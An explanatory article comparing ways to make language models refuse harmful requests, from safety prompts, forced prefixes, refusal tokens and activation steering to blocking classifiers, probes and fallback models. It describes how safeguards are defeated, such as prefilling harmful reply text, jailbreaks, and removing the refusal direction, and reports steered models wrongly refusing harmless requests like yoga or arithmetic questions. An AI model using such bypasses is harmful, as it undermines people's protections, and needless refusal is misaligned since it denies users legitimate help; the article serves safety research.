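# Eliciting a model's own refusals versus blocking requests outright

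## Two ways to stop a harmful answer

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developer has further trained as an assistant. Developers do not want the assistant to help with certain requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or working malware.

Once a model is in use, a developer can make it more likely to refuse by adding instructions, fixing the first words of its reply, or changing the numbers inside the network as it runs. The developer can also use a separate system to block the request or the reply. Many developers do both, on top of training the model to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, the others limit the damage. Layering also makes it harder to tell which safeguard stopped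 an answer, because the same refusal message can come from the model or from a separate filter.

### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of *layers*. As Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, each layer combines its result with its input, so information builds up from layer to layer. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's *activations*. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again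 for the next one.

Activations differ with every text, but the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay the same until someone retrains the model.

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a reply's first words strongly influence the rest. The input also includes the user's message, which the developer's software wraps in markers that show where the message ends and the reply begins. The software usually adds a *system prompt* before the message, which gives standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits. The network processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

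A *base model*, which has had only its initial training on large amounts of text, has little tendency to refuse. Developers instil that tendency through *refusal training*. They typically start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies that include refusals, and then use methods that reward the replies people prefer. The resulting refusals can be quite formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

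Refusal training changes a model's weights before deployment, while the interventions compared here act on the running model, so a developer can switch them off without retraining. How many harmful answers are left for them to stop depends on the training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in three ways and tested it on harmful requests, most of which used a known *jailbreak*, an input designed to get past safeguards. The untrained model gave the harmful answer 65.5% of the time. Training it to imitate good replies reduced that to 34.3%, training it to imitate replies that first reason about safety reduced it to 6.7%, and a preference method called ORPO reduced it to 1.2%.

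### Who writes the reply, and what rules out an answer

Two questions separate the methods. Who writes the text that the user receives? And what settles that this text is not an answer?

With a *nudge*, the developer makes the model more likely to refuse. The model still writes the reply, and its own token-by-token computation determines whether it refuses. A refusal that the model writes only because of the nudge is an *elicited refusal*. With a *block*, a separate system labels the request or the answer as not allowed, and the user receives a fixed notice, an error code or a reply from a different model.

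Nudging a model to refuse only makes a refusal more likely, so the model may still answer a harmful request even when the nudge works as designed. A block always stops the answer when it triggers, so its mistakes are blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones.

Surveys usually sort safeguards by timing instead. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, divides them into those that act before, during and after the model's processing, and *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses the same three stages. This helps engineers see where a safeguard will add delay. But the "during" group in *AlignTree* includes both systems that inspect activations to detect and block a prompt and systems that alter activations and let the model continue writing. Sorting by where a refusal comes from would separate the two.

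### A burglar and a homeowner

Suppose one person asks a model how to break into a neighbour's house unnoticed. Another asks how burglars usually get into houses, because there have been thefts on their street and their back door is old. The two requests use similar words, but only the first is harmful.

With no safeguard, a base model will try to continue both the burglar's request and the homeowner's. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful text for 68.6% of the instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it. A commercial chat model has been through refusal training, so it will probably refuse the burglar and help the homeowner without any other safeguard.

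The developer can add a reminder to the system prompt telling the model not to assist with crimes. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a variant called self-reminder as a baseline, which puts safety reminders both before and after the user's message. The burglar's request and the homeowner's now come with the same reminder, so the method depends on how well the model can tell which request it applies to. Companies rely on this method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that updates to the Claude app's system prompt largely resolved the problem while the company worked on a fix in training.

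A *forced prefix* is an opening that the developer writes for the reply, such as "I apologize, but I cannot", and that the model has to continue. With that opening, the share of harmful replies from base Llama-2-7B dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. However, the homeowner's reply also starts this way unless something limits the prefix's use. The model can also still give a harmful answer after the opening. In *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a small, safer model influenced the first six tokens of a mathematics model's replies, and the mathematics model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

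A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations as it runs, shifting them towards the pattern typical of refusals. The model then writes the refusal itself, including the reasons, which can be absurd. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered Google's Gemma 7B this way and asked it for three health benefits of yoga. It declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The added numbers caused the refusal, and the model produced a reason to fit. A homeowner asking about locks could get a similar response.

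A blocking classifier is a separate model that scores the request, or the reply as the main model writes it. If the score passes a set threshold, the user sees a notice, regardless of what the main model would have written. This stops the burglar, but the homeowner gets an answer only if the classifier can distinguish two requests that share many words.

Chawla and colleagues measured four of these five set-ups on one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with Meta's Llama Guard as the blocking classifier. They counted refusals by looking for stock refusal phrases. The figures are percentages of requests refused:

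| Set-up | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench standard (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Forced prefix | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard on the request | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard on the reply | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 |

The safety prompt had no effect, probably because a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to refuse requests. The prefix and the classifier both stopped most harmful requests, but they also turned away many homeowners, and the classifier turned away more of them. No company would offer a bare eight-billion-parameter base model to the public, so these results are better evidence about the mechanisms than about current products.

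A system prompt can greatly affect how often a model with refusal training gives harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several chat models to disable refusal, then tested them with and without their default system prompts. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with its prompt and 79.9% without it. The prompt made little difference for Alibaba's Qwen 7B (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). Llama-2's prompt has explicit safety rules and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone did not explain the gap.

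### Cases that look like both

Plenty of real systems combine parts of a nudge with parts of a block, and the two questions have to sort them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that works on the main model's activations without changing them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that monitors every exchange token by token. If its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe is part of a block even though it works on activations, as steering does, because it doesn't affect what the model writes. The refusal would arrive even if the model were halfway through a fluent answer. AlignTree, by Goren and colleagues, is also a block. It feeds activations to a set of 50 small decision trees and rejects any prompt that scores too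 high. One of its inputs is how far the activations already lie along the *refusal direction*, the direction in activation space along which movement makes refusal more or less likely. Arditi and colleagues instead push activations along that direction to elicit refusals.

A classifier can instead switch steering on. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the software compares the activations for a prompt with a stored pattern for harmful requests, and adds the refusal vector only when the match crosses a threshold. This gate makes a yes-or-no decision, as in a block, but it decides only whether to steer. The model still writes the reply and could still answer the request, so the method is a nudge rather than a block. The gate removes most of the yoga problem, in which steering makes the model refuse harmless requests. With gated steering, Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7% of harmful requests, up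 from 45.8%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from zero to 2.2%. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, a much easier test than the homeowner's question. The method can fail if the gate misjudges the request or the steering is too weak. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later gated design, prioritizes avoiding false alarms because the gate runs on every input and needless steering spoils a good answer.

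*Fallback* hands a flagged request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. The user may well receive a full and friendly answer, but fallback still counts as a block because a classifier kept Fable 5 from answering and a different model wrote the reply. Anthropic's own setup supports this classification. When the classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the apps send it to the weaker model and tell the user which model that is. In the developer interface, the default is to stop the request and return a reason.

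Fallback is gentler than a bare notice, but it still limits what the original model can be used for. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic writes that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design now go to the newer Opus 5, and concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". Opus 5 has its own safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks the activations on every request, and a fallback to Opus 4.8 for exchanges that raise cybersecurity flags.

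The last case, degradation, fits neither category because the model still answers, only less well. A developer can use prompts or steering vectors to make answers worse without making refusal more likely. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic at first did this in Fable 5 for some requests about building AI models, then withdrew the measure. Degradation also complicates scoring, because a test that looks for refusals will record a failed safeguard where a test of the answer's usefulness might record a success.

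### Counting errors and costs

The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests with an attack and call the share of harmful answers to plain requests the "harmfulness rate", while Nguyen and colleagues use "attack success rate" for both. Who judges the answers matters more than the terminology. On harmful requests, Chawla and colleagues found refusal phrases in 16.9% of the replies from base Llama-3.1-8B, yet automatic judges rated 49.1% of them harmless. The difference came from garbled or repetitive text that neither refused nor helped, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate.

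The *false refusal rate* is the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses or a classifier blocks. It depends heavily on which acceptable requests are tested. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 harmless prompts that, like the homeowner's, resemble harmful ones, and they were written that way on purpose. A company is more likely to report on its ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of them. That figure includes requests it was right to flag, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The figure doesn't show how often the system flagged requests like the homeowner's. Few people ask about burglary methods on a given day, so a classifier could block most of those who do with almost no effect on the total.

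*Compute overhead* is the extra calculation that a safeguard needs. A steering vector requires little more than an addition at the chosen layers, and a system prompt only lengthens the input. Separate classifiers need more computation. Goren and colleagues estimate that Llama Guard requires two extra model runs per request, as well as hosting a second model, and that a method in which several models discuss the request requires twenty extra runs. Probes add little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

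When a safeguard acts on requests that score above a chosen threshold, lowering the threshold reduces attack success but increases false refusals. Methods that elicit the model's own refusals can have thresholds too. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every refusal with a special token, then had the software insert that token whenever the model gave it a probability above a chosen value. Lowering that value increased both correct and false refusals.

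Where to set the threshold is a judgement about which error is worse. Goren and colleagues made theirs explicit by picking the threshold that maximises

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of rejected prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the system rejects. They set β to 0.2, which gives precision 25 times the weight of recall and so favours the homeowner. For one Qwen model, the best threshold was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

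Changing the threshold within a given system only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better system can reduce both. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning left Google's Gemma-2-9B with an attack success rate of 31.0% and a false refusal rate of 36.0% on XSTest. Training on replies that reason about safety before answering reduced these to 7.9% and 0.8%. A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works well, because the safeguard may simply refuse a lot. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse the same 0.1% share of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, before comparing how many attacks got through.

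## Eliciting refusals with prompts and opening words

A safety instruction in the system prompt and a forced "Sorry" at the start of the reply both work by adding tokens to the text the model continues, and every later token depends on them.

### How a few words change the odds

The probability of a whole reply is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

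The bar means "given", and the context is the system prompt plus the user's message. A reminder changes the context, so it can alter every factor. A forced prefix leaves the context unchanged but fixes the first few tokens, which alters the factors for all later tokens.

In an example with invented numbers, a model opens its reply to the burglar with "Sorry" half the time. It refuses in 96% of the replies that open with "Sorry" and 4% of the others, so its overall chance of refusing is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 50%. It opens its reply to the homeowner with "Sorry" only 1% of the time, and it refuses in 60% of those replies, because "Sorry" may be expressing sympathy about the thefts. After any other opening it always helps, so the homeowner's chance of a refusal is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%.

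If a reminder then multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by nine for both people, the burglar's odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%, and the homeowner's go from 1:99 to 1:11, a probability of about 8%.

| Invented example | Burglar refused | Homeowner refused |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 0.6% |
| Reminder | 87% | 5% |
| Forced "Sorry" | 96% | 60% |

This reminder doesn't distinguish between the two requests. It works fairly well because the model already gave "Sorry" a much higher probability for the burglar than for the homeowner. Forcing the word removes that difference, and whether the homeowner gets help then depends on what the model writes next. A real reminder would also change the probabilities of later words, which the example holds fixed.

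### Reminders around the user's message

In 2023, when users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on public websites, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, introduced the self-reminder. Its two sentences, one on each side of the user's message, told ChatGPT to be responsible and said that it "should not generate harmful or misleading content". The researchers combined 58 jailbreaks with ten harmful instructions and measured the attack success rate on four models of the time:

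| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

ChatGPT's starting figure is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that already worked on it more than 20% of the time. Vicuna was the exception among the models, with most attacks still working after the reminder was added. Its developers had trained it to chat without much emphasis on values.

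Putting a reminder both before and after the message protected ChatGPT better than using either one alone, and the one before did more than the one after. The reminders mostly withstood two attacks that Xie and colleagues wrote to target them. They did much worse against a multi-step attack to extract private email addresses. For the addresses most likely to be familiar to the model, they lowered the attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

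They found few side effects on ordinary tasks such as translation and summarising. On one test of logical inference, accuracy dropped from 72.9% to 69.0%, which they link to the model giving more cautious, neutral answers. But none of these tasks resembled a harmful request, so we can infer little from them about how the homeowner would fare.

### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt might help by making the model better at recognising harm, or by making it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. To find out which, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, wrote 100 pairs of "how to" questions. Each pair shared a verb, so one question might ask about disposing of evidence and the other about disposing of recycling. They put the questions to eight open chat models, with and without three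 safety prompts, and compared the activations at the last token before the reply.

Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the models refused, without noticeably widening the gap between them. The reminder in the invented example does something similar.

A safety prompt's effect on behaviour depended on how much room for improvement a model had. Llama-2's chat model complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding its official prompt couldn't reduce compliance, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. OpenChat 3.5, which had no comparable safety training, complied with 67% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt and 12% with the same prompt, while its refusals of harmless questions rose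 only from 0% to 2%. The prompt's wording also mattered. An early Mistral model complied with 65% of harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with the full Llama-2 prompt and 55% with a shortened version.

If an ordinary prompt pushes everything towards refusal, a better one would push harmful requests one way and harmless requests the other. Zheng and colleagues trained such a prompt. They directly adjusted the numbers that stand for the prompt's words, leaving the model's weights alone. Their method first compresses the activations *x* for a question into four numbers, *g(x)*, and fits a refusal score to them:

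f(x) = w · g(x) + b

A higher score means that the model is likelier to refuse. Training then compares each question's score under the new prompt with its score under the original one. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the quantity to minimise is

- −log σ(f(new) − f(original)) for a harmful question
- −log [1 − σ(f(new) − f(original))] for a harmless question

The loss decreases as refusal scores rise for harmful questions and fall for harmless ones. A further term penalises changes to the rest of the activations, because optimising four numbers alone could damage everything else. When Zheng and colleagues left this term out, the models' answers to ordinary instructions got much worse.

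Training needed only the 200 paired questions. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench was 49.4% with no prompt, 10.3% with the handwritten prompt and 1.4% with the learned prompt. False refusals on new harmless questions fell from 7.1% with the handwritten prompt to 2.0% with the learned one. Those questions came from the same generator as the training set, and Zheng and colleagues had discarded any that GPT-3.5 refused, so they were easier than the homeowner's question.

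One of their checks supports the idea that the models could already recognize harmful questions but needed a push towards refusing them. When the prompt was trained without the refusal term, but still with a term that kept harmful and harmless questions distinguishable, compliance on AdvBench stayed at 10.0%.

People also can't read a learned prompt as they can an ordinary one. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to the learned numbers, they got almost exactly the original handwritten text. The changes that affected the model's behavior were too small to show up as words.

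### System prompts in a deployed product

These experiments used small models that are now old, and a company's system prompt today is usually far more specific than a reminder to be responsible. Closer to current practice, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 compares results for the model through the developer interface with no system prompt and in the Claude app with a near-final version of the app's prompt. The September card for its successor, Fable 5.1, repeats the comparison.

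| Measure | Model | No system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 98.51% (±0.14) |
| | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| False refusals | Fable 5 | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.49% (±0.07) |
| | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Appropriate handling of self-harm conversations | Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| | Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

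The first two measures use single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The third uses whole conversations in which another Claude model plays the user, and Fable's replies count as appropriate only if it behaves well throughout.

The columns in the June figures may differ in more than the system prompt. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, and notes that both prompts and classifier settings vary between products. Some of the harmless responses in the app could therefore have come from a block. The September figures are a cleaner test of the prompt, because Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 without production safeguards such as real-time probes. In that test, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 5.33% to 0.47%.

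As a side effect, false refusals rose slightly, from none to about one in 300 on sensitive but acceptable requests. They rose for every model for which the two cards give both figures. Claude Sonnet 5's overall rate went from 0.59% to 1.54%. These increases are far smaller than the one Zheng and colleagues measured in Llama-2.

A harmless response isn't always a refusal, and many of the failures that the prompt corrected weren't simple failures to refuse. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's most common problem was with illegal drugs. It would decline the explicit request, such as one for an injection dose, but then give related practical detail. In June, Anthropic had already changed Fable 5's default prompt to make the model withhold doses, timing and drug combinations even when the user presented the request as harm reduction. A general reminder might not have helped, since the model was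 already trying to reduce harm.

The self-harm results are even less about refusal. The margins of error are wide, but the ranges for the two columns don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Reviewers mostly objected to poor advice from Fable 5, such as substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, or a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned. Instructions in the app's prompt made both less common. They were less effective against a third problem, agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping, which Anthropic described as "less responsive to system prompt steering". By September the app's prompt included language aimed at that problem in Fable 5.1, but it still only partly worked.

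A prompt that helps one model may not help another. In the June tests of conversations about child safety, Fable 5's rate of appropriate responses rose from 88% without a system prompt to 96% in the app, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 92% (±3) to 85% (±4).

Prompts are quick to revise, so they are useful between training runs, but published results soon go out of date. In September, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 99.54% for Fable 5 in the app, up from 98.51% in June. It attributes changes in older models' figures to routine updates to its tests. A revised prompt could also explain this increase, since the rate without a prompt stayed at 96.94%.

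### A refusal token with a threshold

The refusal token of Jain and colleagues avoids forcing the same opening on every request, because the software inserts it only when

P(refusal token | context) > T

Here T is the threshold the developer chooses. The refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal. Of 1,048 replies that began with it, a judging model counted 29 as answers. Many of these came from requests for a personal opinion, where the model would say it had no opinions and then set out the evidence anyway. Of 323 replies that began with the token the model had learned to put before answers, 46 were refusals.

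Lowering T barely increased refusals of unsafe requests, but it made the model refuse many more acceptable ones. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse five kinds of request, including unsafe requests, questions with missing information, and questions beyond the model's abilities. When the model chose its tokens in the usual way, it refused 99.5% of unsafe requests and 13.3% of acceptable requests that resembled ones it should refuse. Setting T to 0.1 raised these rates to 100% and 22.8%. Because the model already refused nearly all unsafe requests, most of the benefit was in the other four categories.

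Giving each category its own token avoids much of this increase in false refusals. Setting T to 0.1 for only two of the weaker categories raised refusals in one of them from 85.6% to 93.6%, while false refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could adjust the tokens that need it and leave the one for unsafe requests unchanged.

The training data affected false refusals more than the threshold did. Without about 1,000 training examples of acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones, Jain and colleagues' model with a single refusal token falsely refused 32.9% of such requests. With those examples included, the rate was 13.3%. A threshold can only act on the probabilities the model has learned, and without the examples the model assigns too high a probability to refusing the homeowner.

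### Reopening the reply partway through

All these nudges act at or before the start of the reply. If an attack gets the model to begin a harmful reply, the harmful text already in the context makes more of it likely, partly because safety training mainly affects the first tokens. Some developer interfaces let the caller write the start of the reply, which makes such an attack easy. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of a harmful reply were enough to cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open models they tested.

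Their remedy reuses the markers that announce the start of the assistant's reply. These are formatting, but during refusal training they come just before every refusal, so the model learns to associate them with deciding whether to refuse. The method has four steps:

1. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply so far.
2. It adds the markers to the copy, as though a new reply were about to begin.
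3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the copy and the original continues.

The model can open its reply again, now with its partial answer in view. This helps because a disguised request may look harmless even when the answer looks harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared activations in Llama 3.1 8B at different points in harmful and harmless replies. At the start, activations from the two kinds of reply overlapped. As the replies grew longer, activations at the inserted markers separated the two kinds increasingly clearly, while activations at the last ordinary word did not.

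In tests on Gemma-2-9B, the model's reply began with 500 tokens of harmful text. Without the method, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of harmful requests. With it, the model refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time, depending on the set. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens without the method, but was over 95% after 500 with it.

On XSTest's harmless prompts, the check caused false refusals in 6.2% of cases with Gemma. Gemma alone refused 14.0% of these prompts, and the check can only add to those refusals, so the lower figure isn't an improvement. Asking the model whether its reply so far was harmful caught more attacks, at least 95% on each of the four sets, but raised false alarms on 20.6% of the XSTest prompts. It worked poorly on models that reason at length before answering.

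If the software streams each token as the model writes it, the user may see up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the first check, and the method can't take those back. The method also depends on the developer controlling the software, since anyone running an open model can switch the checks off.

### What a prompt can't draw out

The method worked better on models with better safety training, and less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker training. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that uses a probe to read the activations at the markers and stops the reply if they indicate harm. This is a block, and it caught nearly every attack even on the DeepSeek model. The activations contained the information that the reply was harmful, but the model didn't refuse when given the chance.

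Vicuna's small gain from the self-reminder fits the same pattern. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder helps only a model that has already learned the values in question. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is an even clearer case, because it refused no more often with a safety prompt than without one.

OpenChat complicates this explanation. It had no heavy safety training, yet a prompt cut its compliance with harmful questions from 67% to 12%. It had learned to follow instructions, and its activations already differed between harmful and harmless questions, so an instruction to refuse harmful ones may have been enough. But those were plain questions, while Vicuna faced jailbreaks chosen because they worked. When Zheng and colleagues tested a different version of Vicuna on plain questions, the same prompt reduced its compliance from 21% to 5%. Instruction-following can make up for some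 missing safety training when nobody is attacking the model, but a jailbreak adds a competing instruction.

Models can fail to follow an instruction to refuse even when nobody is attacking them. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that accept both images and text and have little safety training. They used the system prompt to tell each model to answer questions only on certain school subjects and refuse questions on others. The models refused between 0% and 3.5% of the forbidden questions in one science set, and between 2% and 29.5% in a harder set covering many subjects.

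The prompt made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse more often, but some of those refusals had little to do with the rule. When the permitted subject was mathematics, human reviewers found that the model refused 18.0% of the forbidden questions and 35.0% of the permitted ones.

These tests use harmless geography questions, so they show how well the models follow a rule about refusing, not how they handle harmful requests. The models are also old and small, and a current commercial model would probably do much better. But a developer who builds on a small open model can't assume that a line in the system prompt will be enough to make it refuse.

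The same models could write refusals. Yang and colleagues placed a fixed opening such as "Sorry," after each forbidden question and recorded how it changed the models' activations. They then trained a small add-on network, using 200 forbidden and 200 permitted questions, to reproduce that change when a question was forbidden. With the add-on, the models refused at least 78.5% of forbidden questions in every test. The add-on had learned from examples which questions to refuse, which the models had failed to work out from the system prompt.

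## Eliciting refusals by changing activations

Forcing a reply to start with "Sorry" influences the rest of it by changing the activations the model uses to compute its next tokens. Steering makes a similar change directly, without adding words.

On its own, steering makes a model refuse nearly everything. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to confine the effect to harmful requests.

### Finding the refusal direction

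In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by subtraction. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations just before the reply, and averaged each group number by number:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

To steer the model, the software replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αr

where α is the strength. With α = 1, as in their tests, the software adds the whole difference between the two groups.

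Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 0). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. The homeowner's question about burglars has activations (1, 2), so the model answers it. Adding r moves them to (4, 2), and the model refuses. At a strength of 0.4, they would move only to (2.2, 2), and the model would still answer. A real model has no such sharp cut-off, but it has the same problem because the vector shifts every request by the same amount, whatever the request is about.

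In a real model, r can also be measured in many places, because each layer and each marker token between the user's message and the reply gives a different vector. Arditi and colleagues tested all of these vectors on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that worked best. They then added it to every token at a single layer.

They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models normally answered everyday instructions like the one about yoga, but refused them when the vector was added. Removing the direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal. Those models are now old, but later methods still mostly start from a subtraction like this one.

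The vector r could reflect harm, refusal or both, because the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones both in what they ask for and in whether the model refuses them. Other researchers have chosen comparisons that separate the two. Lee and colleagues followed each of 100 harmless instructions with typical refusing and complying openings, so that only the openings differed. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Both comparisons produced vectors that elicit refusals, which fits with other evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

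### Adding the vector only to some requests

The gated method of Lee and colleagues, conditional activation steering or CAST, combines a refusal vector v with a condition vector c, which represents the kind of request to act on:

h′ = h + f · αv

Here f is 1 if h matches c closely enough, and 0 otherwise. The software measures the match as the *cosine similarity* between h and the part of h that lies along c. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

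In the two-number example, let c be (1, 0), let v be the same as r, and set the threshold for a match at 0.8. The burglar words a request so that it lands at (2, 0.5), where the model would answer. The part along c is (2, 0) and the similarity is 0.97, which is above the threshold, so the software adds v. The request moves to (5, 0.5) and the model refuses. The homeowner's question has a similarity of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the software doesn't change it.

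In some layers of a real model, harmful requests match c less well than harmless ones, so a search over training examples picks the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer when the match is above or below that threshold. Once a request triggers steering, the software keeps adding the vector for the rest of the reply. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%.

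Developers can also combine conditions, for instance so that the model refuses requests for either hate speech or legal opinions. If they reverse the comparison, the model refuses everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This works best when the permitted subject is very unlike the others.

Later tests of CAST, all by researchers comparing it with their own methods, gave conflicting results. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 38.1% to 63.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 30.3% to 34.1% for Gemma-2-9B and from 41.4% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CAST can tell plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, but that jailbreaks look too much like harmless requests.

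*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benefit on Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.6% to 67.3%, but the model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems fell to zero, apparently because the gate misclassified the problems as harmful requests. *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. CAST raised its resistance to jailbreaks from 44.0% to 98.6% but cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 84.7% to 24.7%. The model refused to work out how many grams of chips someone could eat within a calorie limit, on the grounds that the food could cause harm. In the same study, however, CAST reduced the mathematics accuracy of Qwen3-8B only from 91.3% to 87.0%.

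The three studies used different attacks, which explains some of the disagreement. Each team also had to fit the gate to each model, and a poorly fitted gate can miss attacks or react to arithmetic. *PatchBench* (2026), a later comparison, isolates the gate's effect by giving gated and ungated steering the same refusal vector and strength.

Luo and colleagues kept the gate but changed its input. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an ordinary activation mixes a request's subject with details of wording and context. They instead used only the output of the feed-forward network, a component of each layer that seems to retrieve stored knowledge, on the theory that a disguised request still triggers retrieval of knowledge about its real subject. The software compares this output with averages for harmful and harmless requests, and steers the model if the output is closer to the harmful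 average by a set margin. With this gate, Gemma 3 4B resisted 97.4% of jailbreaks and got 84.3% of the mathematics problems right, almost as many as without steering.

### Setting the strength for each request

Even with a perfect gate, a fixed strength may be too weak for some requests. In the two-number example, a jailbreak might put the burglar's request at (−2, 1). Adding r moves it to (1, 1), where the model still answers. The request would cross the line only at a strength above 1.5.

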